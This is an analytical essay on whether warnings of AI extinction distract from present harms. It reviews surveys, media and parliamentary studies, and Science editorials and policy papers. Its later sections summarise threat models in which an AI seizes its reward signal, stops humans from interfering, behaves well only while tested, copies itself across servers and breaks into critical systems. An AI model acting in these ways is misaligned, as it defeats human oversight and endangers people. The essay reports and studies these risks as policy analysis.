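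The calculations therefore favour heavy spending under a wide range of assumptions, but outside that range the case weakens quite suddenly. Bigger claims need a closer look at *r*. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate that even if the risk is as low as LeCun estimates, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. But that figure is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no one knows how to do.

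### Far-fetched fears

If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are big enough, anyone with a shocking enough story can demand action. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the example, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward, and you hand it over because there is a minute chance that the promise is true. Price thinks one of the NASA officials may have had a similar thought when he asked how long he was supposed to wait.

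Price replies that this worry is reasonable in general, and that people have to rely on the experts who raise a concern to sort serious dangers from silly ones. But he thinks the worry doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that people cite are "very far from tiny". His evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a 2021 survey of people who already worked on dangers from AI, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about existential risk. However, a later survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, gave median answers of 5% or 10% depending on the question.

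*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the same forum, suggests that it is normal to guard against risks of one in a million or more. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that they will almost certainly never face, and astronomers look out for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, though the chance of such an impact is perhaps one in a million per century or less. One reader of the essay proposed a test that seems better, which is to take a tiny probability seriously if it rests on solid evidence, as the asteroid figure does, and to distrust it if somebody more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

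Particle physicists had this argument a generation earlier. Around 2000, some people feared that a new collider might create an exotic form of matter and start a runaway reaction that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied with a calculation that put the probability below 2 in 100,000, and some of them considered this safe enough. In *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent recalls pointing out to resistant colleagues that this limit still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths. He does not conclude that every such fear should stop an experiment. Before people act on this kind of calculation, he wants them to have reliable limits on the probability and the impact, and to check how many other speculative dangers would score as high. Comparing dangers in this way is a useful defence against the mugger, because countless other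 stories are as plausible as his.

The probabilities given for AI are much larger than in the collider case, but they have a weaker basis. Arvind Narayanan (one of Lazar's co-authors on the reply to the extinction statement) and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large impact from thousands of small ones. Extinction by AI has no such record and no theory to base estimates on, so forecasters have only "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The higher estimates among the AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower ones among the specialists.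 Forecasters' track records can't settle whose estimates are right either. If a forecaster were perfect except for never going below 1%, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts for the fault to show up reliably in the scores.

Price added an answer to this kind of objection in the journal version of his paper. He writes that probabilities in risk management are commonly imprecise and disputed, and that people derive them from experts' qualitative judgements. NASA's engineers had no large trials to rely on either. Since doing nothing is also a choice, people have to choose using the rough numbers they have.

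That is right, but rough numbers are sometimes enough. The precaution that costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk would save about $2.4 trillion on the AI experts' median estimate and about $300 billion on the forecasting specialists', so the two groups could agree to pay for it despite disagreeing about the size of the risk. The most sceptical forecasters might still refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about measures that restrict what people may do, such as a ban on releasing powerful models openly. Such a ban would heavily burden some companies and researchers, who could fairly ask a government to justify it with more than a guess.

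### Precautions that fail or backfire

Price wrote much less about whether any precaution would work. Low confidence in a remedy does not defeat his case, because one can average over the possible outcomes, but some remedies may increase the danger. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of cutting the danger by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%. On average it cuts the danger by 0.2%, which is worth $160 billion, given a 1 in 100 chance of extinction and the other figures above. At even odds it is worth nothing, and if the odds are reversed, it does $160 billion of expected damage. Enormous stakes magnify the harm from a bad remedy as much as the benefit from a good one, so they cannot make up for not knowing which kind a remedy is.

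This is a real problem for several proposals from 2023. Hinton, for example, feared that a pause would give China the lead. If he was right, and if Chinese developers had been less careful, a pause could have increased the danger. International law offers little help in choosing measures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, a letter about AI systems that evolve, appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. But someone first has to find out which measures are cost-effective. Research is one of the safer first steps, since it usually costs much less than a ban and can show whether a larger measure would help.

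Nature's editors had in effect made an argument of this kind. They claimed that talk of doomsday fuels a race between governments that could end in catastrophic war, which would make the warning a precaution that backfires. By Price's principle, people should look into a claim about catastrophe even when there is little evidence for it, but he doesn't discuss the editors' claim in those terms. He quotes only the part of the passage about technology companies profiting.

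### Attention and power

Most of the editorial was about who gets attention and who gets to speak, and a principle about probability does not address either very well. On attention, Price and Connelly first reply that it is absurd to suppose people can't worry about two things at once. They add that nearer harms and larger dangers make each other worse. If addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health, for instance, society will be less able to cope with every other threat.

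This is too quick, because a minister's diary or a summit's guest list really is limited. Price concedes in his own paper that time and money are finite and that people have to choose. He thinks this favours a "joined-up approach", so that specialists don't waste effort. But the formula makes things harder for him than he allows. Imagine that biased welfare software is certain to do $10 billion worth of damage and that a new law would prevent half of it. The law saves $5 billion, and the measure in the first row of the table saves $800 billion. Anyone who funded whichever measure saved most would attend to extinction first, and victims of the software would have reason to complain. The usual way out is that returns diminish: once the best safety projects have their money, the next billion does less good there than it would elsewhere. That is plausible, but Price doesn't argue it. (Whether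 talk of extinction has in fact drawn attention away from present harms is a matter for experiments.)

Price says even less about power. His advice to listen to experts assumes that people already agree on who the experts are, but Amba Kak's complaint in the editorial was that industry leaders were deciding this. He does answer the suggestion that the worry belongs to industry or the fringe, by pointing to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who gave the BBC's prestigious Reith Lectures in 2021. He also says that decision-makers should filter out attacks on a messenger's motives unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice, an exception that plainly applies when the messenger runs an AI company.

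The formula has the same gap. It represents the cost as a single *c*, so it doesn't show who bears that cost, who chose the precaution or who estimated the probability. For this reason, some critics regard any ranking of risks as a political act, and a better estimate of *p* would not satisfy them.

### Treating both kinds of risk together

In August 2023 Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in TIME that present harms and extinction risk have the same causes. This argument comes closer to the editors' concerns. Brauner and Chan were doctoral students, at Oxford and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, respectively, and had helped to draft the extinction statement and gather its signatures.

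One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. A US health system used software to direct care to the patients who needed it most, measuring need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software unintentionally discriminated against them. People who fear superintelligence fear the same mistake in a system that can resist correction. The other cause is competition without accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then insulted and threatened users. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, relied on AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty.

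Brauner and Chan propose four remedies that would help with both kinds of harm. The public should have more control over computing power and data, which private companies now use as they like. Independent auditors should examine how laboratories develop their systems. People should oversee critical decisions, and nobody should use AI for purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons. Companies should spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe, and governments should pay for much more research outside industry. The first remedy addresses the editors' complaint about executives better than anything in Price's paper.

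Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the overlap has limits. The health system could have fixed its software by choosing a better measure of need, but engineers would have learned little from that about controlling a superintelligent machine. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing prejudice from training data, which may be urgent for someone worried about discrimination but useless against a system that escapes control.

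Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called the division a mistake. They described two seemingly separate research communities, one working on problems such as privacy and biased algorithms and the other on the possibility of broadly superhuman AI, and argued that the two sets of problems had many connections. Price borrows their point that early choices constrain later ones. For example, the rules governments write for today's chatbots may determine what powers a regulator has when a more dangerous system arrives.

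Four years later the communities were further apart, and Price called the polarisation "a wholly unnecessary distraction". A forum reader had worried that Nature's headline would make AI risk a partisan issue. Another reader there thought the editors might have a point, because the public can help decide what happens with today's AI but can contribute little to technical research on superintelligence. Someone replied that researchers and policymakers also read Nature and would take the headline as advice on what to work on. No one on the forum had evidence that the headline had polarised anything. If it did, the damage would show up in *r*, because a safety law that needs votes from both parties cannot pass if one of them has decided that the danger is a myth.

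## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Nature's editors offered little evidence for their claims about cause and effect, but researchers have since collected some. Talk of extinction could do the damage the editors feared by making people care less about present harms, using up lawmakers' time, or weakening the case for regulating AI companies. Only the effect on public concern has been properly tested in experiments.

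### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments in the first half of 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about existential threats from AI, one about its immediate dangers and one about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike. In Study 1, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Study 2, they rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. In Study 3, they rated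 all three.

The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the ratings of people who read nothing. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

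| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

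The only fall is in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi tested for it again three weeks later in a larger sample, Study 3, and found a small rise instead. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on that rise, so the result is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.4 points but compatible with a fall of 0.1. Study 3 also had no British participants, who had made up half of Study 2.

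The paper's title, which states that such narratives "do not distract", is therefore a little stronger than the result. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but expected both to have about the same impact. This is odd, since an existential harm would end humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference.

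The larger problem is that participants did not have to choose between harms when rating them and could give every one ten out of ten. (The first two studies also asked for rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction claim on the ratings.) Distraction involves competition for limited resources, such as time, money and space on a page. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about welfare software, but the headlines in the experiments displaced nothing. Most participants had also lived through a year of such warnings, and five more headlines may not add much. Nor can the experiments show how editors, funders or legislators behave, because they did not measure those groups' decisions.

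Campaigners have similar evidence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, but that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer problems such as lost jobs and poor mental health. They didn't test for distraction, but if talk of extinction hardly moves the public, it is unlikely to distract them much.

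*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people humanise chatbots, still treats the distraction claim as contested. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but one that leaves open whether institutions are distracted.

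### News and opinion pages

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of news articles on AI with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT came out. But many of the later articles mentioned "AI risks" without explaining which, so the figures can't show whether coverage of one kind of danger displaced coverage of another.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted the dangers by type. They used a language model to find and classify 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content. Another 20.0% covered the safety and failures of AI systems. This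 last category includes extinction along with ordinary malfunctions, so runaway AI can hardly have featured in more than a fifth of the articles. (The researchers could read only articles outside paywalls, and so may have missed much of what officials and executives read.)

Sweden's opinion pages were similar. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion articles about AI from leading newspapers, the latest from October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks, and the rest as not mainly about risk. Articles on short-term risks also increased most after ChatGPT's release. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, and none of those was mainly about long-term risk. One of the researchers had written an article in the sample, headlined (in translation) "Scaremongering about AI hides the real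 problems", and left a colleague to classify it.

*Why They Disagree*, a collection of opinions from people who argue about AI risk in public, contains 209 conclusions about extinction, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. The collection is not a sample of all public debate, but it suggests that commentators discuss extinction a lot, even if it isn't discussed much in the news.

### Lawmakers' time

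The best data on parliaments concern jobs, one of the harms that Nature's editors wanted people to discuss. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches that covered both therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to about 0.6%.

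Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so they can't show whether such talk slowed this growth. They found that in the debate about work, 55.2% of speakers' proposals were for investing in AI and helping people adopt it, and 21.8% were for regulating or restricting it. If anything displaced proposals for restrictions, it was more likely enthusiasm for AI than talk of extinction.

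Talk of extinction clearly takes up some lawmakers' time, especially in Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, has lobbied legislators one by one. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 of them for the group between late 2024 and May 2025, including members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading ControlAI's campaign in Parliament.

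Legislators could have spent the hours these briefings took on something else. It is less clear that they would have spent them on biased software, since the time may have come from farming or transport. The House of Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, at least, gave MPs an occasion to raise present harms. In Westminster Brief's extract, a speaker warns that people may not get AI back under control, then turns to the electricity that data centres use. Another, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), discusses chatbots that encourage suicide and AI-generated images of child abuse.

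Some legislators had already accepted the distraction claim. A House of Lords committee found the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the committee's view.

### The case for regulation

Nature's editors thought doomsday talk weakens the arguments for regulating AI companies. A US Senate subcommittee heard a lot of such talk in six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified at one of them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony to identify which ideas about AI shaped the discussion.

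Leach concludes that present harms were pushed aside, but blames three ideas other than extinction: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must stay ahead of its rivals. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he did not expect a pause because companies were in a gold rush. Leach is a severe critic of the industry and shares many of the views of Emily Bender, who bluntly made the distraction claim in 2023. If talk of extinction had helped the companies at these hearings, Leach would have had good reason to point it out.

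The hearings do support two of the editors' other complaints. Industry witnesses dominated, and they used rivalry with China to argue for light regulation. The editors believed that talk of all-powerful machines feeds this rivalry, and Leach's study can't rule that out. But the prospect of losing a market is enough for companies to invoke China, even without talk of extinction.

Legislation since 2023 has often dealt with both kinds of harm. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as recruitment and policing, and negotiators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Act's first prohibitions and its duties for general-purpose models both took effect in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*. The prohibitions cover practices such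 as social scoring, in which authorities rate people on their behaviour. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and one paragraph of the Act's preamble lists both loss of control and discrimination as examples. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment software start later. Critics can fairly complain about that order, but the extinction warnings did not stop Europe from adopting these duties.

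In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the safety of powerful models. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) recounts that Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and followed it with a new order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI". A government that wanted fewer rules of any sort thus removed protections against both kinds of harm at once. This fits the argument of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the perspective of those worried about extinction, that concern about one danger of AI usually helps the case for acting on the others.

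Critics are right that some present harms get little official attention. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, classified 684 federal documents about AI, including bills that never passed, from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents rarely discussed environmental harm or the devaluation of human work. In the larger and mostly American collection behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the concentration of power is also among the five least covered risks. But the most covered ones are security flaws, failures of governance, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency, most of which are as much present harms as future ones. Dangers from many AI systems interacting, a rather speculative worry, are near the bottom too. (Both projects leave out general laws, so pollution from a data centre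 may fall under an ordinary environmental statute that neither counts.)

### When attention is scarce

Defenders of the distraction claim can grant nearly all of this and reply that only a few people's attention matters. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, make this case better than Nature's editors did. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to set priorities. People also take cues from one another about what to focus on, so a few prominent warnings can redirect a whole field. Rules designed for a runaway superintelligence may also hinder other goals. A limit on releasing models openly, for example, could make AI companies less transparent and monopolies harder to break.

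Their best example came a few months later, at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Ministers had only two days at the summit, and no survey of the public can show that this agenda took no time from present harms. The organisers answered that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those harms. That division of work is reasonable, provided that the others do their share.

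Funders did not immediately abandon work on AI's present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, compared with about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. On 1 November, the day the summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, grants take months to arrange, and these few foundations may not be typical of research funders.

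Rising totals don't refute the defenders either. ChatGPT increased interest in every aspect of AI, and present harms might have gained even more attention if extinction had not been discussed too. But this reply makes the claim very hard to test, because no amount of growth would count against it. A fairer test would check whether bills on biased software or surveillance fared worse in legislatures that ControlAI lobbied than in similar ones it did not. Without such evidence, the editors' side has more to prove, since it was asking other people to stop talking.

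## Science: signed editorials and papers on extreme risk

In July 2023, a few weeks after Nature's editors had called talk of extinction fearmongering, Science printed an editorial on AI safety by two outside contributors, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. They thought the field of AI safety was too narrow, but they did not object to discussing the danger. In spring 2024, Science printed two policy articles by scientists who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The journal's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, has mostly written about AI's effects on scientific papers.

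### "AI safety on whose terms?"

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, had already co-written a reply to the extinction statement. Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their title is a question about who decides what counts as safe. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the New York research institute Data & Society, summarises their argument that companies and governments were investing heavily in a technical agenda that could not settle how to hold AI developers accountable or how to govern a technology that might transform society. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the remedy as considering AI's risks within the broader "sociotechnical systems" to which AI belongs.

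A sociotechnical system is a machine together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Suppose a welfare office buys software that is right 95% of the time and asks officials to check every refusal. If the office then doubles everyone's caseload, officials stop checking and the errors go through. Either a more accurate model or a manageable caseload would reduce the errors. The Challenger disaster was similar, because engineers knew about the problem with the seals but managers overruled them. Sociotechnical analysis therefore applies to catastrophes as well as biased software, and Data & Society notes that safety engineers have long used it.

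Lazar and Nelson granted that AI might be transformative and that its future dangers needed attention along with its current ones. This limited concession doesn't require believing in superintelligence or estimating the probability of extinction. But it separates them from Nature's editors, who wanted discussion of future dangers to give way to discussion of current ones. Lazar and Nelson wanted to change the methods and membership of a field whose purpose they accepted, and a researcher who fears extinction could agree with most of that.

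That November, Lazar helped run a two-day meeting at Stanford that brought the two camps together. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety researchers as a community with its own forums, forecasts and prize competitions, and close ties to effective altruism. One forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts. Ahmed also thought researchers on fairness and accountability could learn from how well this community organises itself.

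Suppose someone cares about several things but gives a machine a goal that covers only some of them, because the others are hard to measure. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps pursuing this goal will eventually make things arbitrarily bad for that person, because it sacrifices whatever the goal leaves out to get more of what the goal includes. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell later applied the same mathematics to a group of people who each care about something different. If developers ignore what one of them cares about, that person ends up worse off than before, not just without the benefits. A result used to explain why AI might be dangerous is therefore also a reason to consult more people about it. Some audience members doubted how well this applies to real systems. The proof assumes that the things people care about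 are independent of one another, and the conclusion may not follow without that assumption.

Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described to the workshop a project in which 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's own, and was slightly less biased. Other participants asked whether a private company should run such an exercise.

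If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, the greater accountability sought by the sociotechnical approach will not solve that problem, and a fine or lawsuit afterwards may come too late. Accountability could still deter companies from building the system, which may be its main use in preventing extinction.

Some later writers have gone further than Lazar and Nelson. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, arguing that people can build safety into whole systems but never into a model alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety should focus on "the real harms playing out now", which is close to Nature's position in 2023.

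Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also define the field broadly, but they do so to include catastrophe. They propose that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, whether it concerns biased software or autonomous agents, and that each project should be judged on its merits. They argue that the label matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom politicians invite as experts. Amba Kak made the same complaint in Nature, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini's solution is to include researchers working on both kinds of problem.

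### What Holden Thorp writes about

Thorp's first editorial on the new chatbots, *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, came out in January 2023, before any of the warnings. It announced that authors could not use text, figures or images made by AI tools, and that an AI program could not be an author. Science would treat violations as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism. According to Chemistry World, the fear was that fake papers written partly or entirely by such programs would get into the scientific literature. Science relaxed the ban later that year and now allows authors to use these tools if they disclose it.

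Science's editor-in-chief can use the first editorial of each year to reflect on notable developments. Thorp devoted the 2026 one, "Resisting AI slop", to AI, and he was again concerned with the scientific record. Phelan (2026) recounts in *First Editorial of 2026* that Science had used an AI tool to check whether authors shared their data and code. Of 2,680 papers published from 2021 to 2024, 69% had shared data. Thorp concluded that such tools catch errors but need "more human effort, not less", because people have to assess their output. De Miguel and Breindl (2026), in *Top and slop*, considered the editorial nuanced and quoted his advice not to be "swept up by the hype surrounding every AI product".

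In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, a blunter essay on his own website, Thorp (2026) lists eight earlier technologies, from CD-ROMs for chemistry classes to electronic health records, that salespeople told him would save money and labour. Each let him do more, but none saved money. When enthusiasts tell him that this time is different, he is "conditioned never to believe this statement". He expects AI to make life worse for many lower-paid workers by increasing surveillance. He mentions an apocalypse only when describing salespeople's claims that their products will save him from one.

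*AI in scientific publishing*, an editorial from July 2026, developed the same theme. It mocked the "zealots" who promise an age of abundance without disease or drudgery, and compared AI's effect on publishing to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, under which companies watched workers closely to make them work harder. It said publishers now had to check AI-generated papers by hand, which made publishing slower and more expensive.

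Three of these four editorials are about authorship and research integrity, one is about AI safety policy, and none is mainly about catastrophic risk. Science has probably published others on AI, since Thorp alone writes an editorial roughly every other week.

In the three editorials on publishing, Thorp criticizes the sales pitch for AI and doesn't pass judgment on extinction. A person can think AI products are overpriced and still fear what their successors will do. But his argument is indirectly relevant, because the promise of abundance and the fear of extinction both depend on AI matching or surpassing people at most intellectual work. Someone who never believes that "this time is different" will doubt both. The eight examples are weak evidence for that doubt. People have to check a new accounting system's output because the system can't do so itself, but AI can increasingly check its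 own.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

In April 2024, Science published "Regulating advanced artificial agents" by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. The paper is about AI that plans over long periods, especially systems trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, developers reward a system for good results, and it learns to do whatever earns more reward.

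They worry that a sufficiently capable system might work out that it could get more reward, more reliably, by taking control of the reward signal than by pleasing the people who send it. Those people could interrupt it, so it would also have a reason to keep them from interfering. Testing may not reveal any of this. A system that can tell it is being tested can behave well until the test is over, so a good result is poor evidence of safety. A test realistic enough to fool the system may also give it enough freedom to do real damage.

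Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build AI systems that do long-term planning above a certain level of capability. Since nobody can safely measure a system's capability after it is built, officials would have to control the resources needed to build it, mainly computing power. The ban would not cover other kinds of AI.

This is a much stronger demand than anything in the pause letter, and it depends on an argument that was largely theoretical in 2024. A few weeks later, Bengio and colleagues cited the article in their own Science paper and wrote that researchers had so far seen systems seize control of their reward "only in theory or lab experiments". The argument about testing is more robust because it applies to any system that can recognise a test and has some reason to pass it, whatever its goals.

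### Managing extreme risks

The second paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, circulated as a preprint from October 2023 and appeared in Science on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award (Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao) and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before Science published it. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell had also signed the April article. Only a few authors worked in industry, among them the chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Several others disclosed ties to AI companies, including Hadfield, who had advised OpenAI until 2023.

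The paper begins with the pace of progress. Spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly tenfold annual growth in the effective computing power behind the leading models. The figure for algorithms comes from a study of computer vision, so it may not hold for chatbots. Technology companies could afford to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. The authors saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level, and thought people must take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas within that decade or the next.

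They then describe two ways of losing control. In the first, a system pursues the wrong goal, for instance because its training data left out situations that it meets later. It might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and break into the systems that run banks or armies. In the second, people hand over control a little at a time, because if AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that insist on human checks will lose to those that don't. Either could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

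That is the paper's only direct mention of extinction. It lists social injustice, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance first, and the authors respond to the distraction claim by writing: "This is not a question of either/or." In support, they cite a TIME article by Brauner, who also co-wrote the Science paper, and Chan. They also want researchers to assess risk "in a societal context" and to build in the values of the many populations that AI will affect, which partly agrees with Lazar and Nelson's position.

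Their proposals for governments go well beyond Nature's recommendations of 2023:

- Strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability, and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can therefore agree on the same law.
- Outside auditors should have access to the inner workings of a frontier model from the start of its development. Nature's editors had asked only for tests before release.
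- Developers should have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical devices already work this way.
- Governments should be ready to license the most capable systems, limit their autonomy or stop their development, and to demand security that can resist state-level hackers.

The safety case puts Huw Price's principle about the burden of proof into regulation. It also brings the paper closer to the April article than the paper's milder tone suggests. The authors accept that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. If that stays true, a developer may be unable to complete a safety case for a very capable agent, and a strict regulator would have to refuse permission. In practice, this would amount to Cohen's ban, except that it would end once somebody found a way to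 show such an agent was safe.

### One to three per cent

The paper's most quotable figure is that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. It rests on two sources, a 2022 study by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of research in three areas of AI safety, and an online almanac of research from the Emerging Technology Observatory. (Acharya is one of the paper's 25 authors.)

The 1–3% share depends on what counts as safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which people often classify elsewhere, so by their definition the share would presumably be higher. The share devoted to extinction is certainly smaller. Tech Policy Press' *From doomsday to due diligence* describes a survey of safety papers in which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. Most of the others concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity, and about two-thirds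 of all the papers proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk. Citing the 1–3% as proof that science neglects existential risk therefore understates the neglect, and may also give the impression that safety researchers work mainly on extinction.

Bengio and colleagues want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This share can't be compared directly with the 1–3%, which counts papers rather than money, so it doesn't imply that safety research should grow at least elevenfold. Companies don't publish all their research, and the third would also pay for work on bias and ethics that the 1–3% may leave out. The fraction is a judgement that safety deserves an effort comparable with the effort to make AI more capable, and the paper doesn't derive it from any calculation of what safety research would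 achieve.

### What Science's name adds

The publisher's announcement, reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, identifies Bengio's paper as a Policy Forum. Science published about one Policy Forum a week in the years that Ruhl and colleagues studied. If the rate was similar in 2024, the editors gave a noticeable share of that spring's Policy Forums to extreme risks from AI. They thought the subject important and the authors worth hearing, and both articles had to pass the journal's selection and review.

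Review can catch factual errors and weak arguments, but it can't establish that AI will escape human control, because there is no experiment to check. A Policy Forum that recommends a ban is still its authors' advice. In its announcement, the publisher mostly attributes such claims to the people making them, with phrases such as "Bengio et al. argue", and it attributes the possible loss of control to researchers. However, it states in its own voice that advanced AI brings risks to society as a whole.

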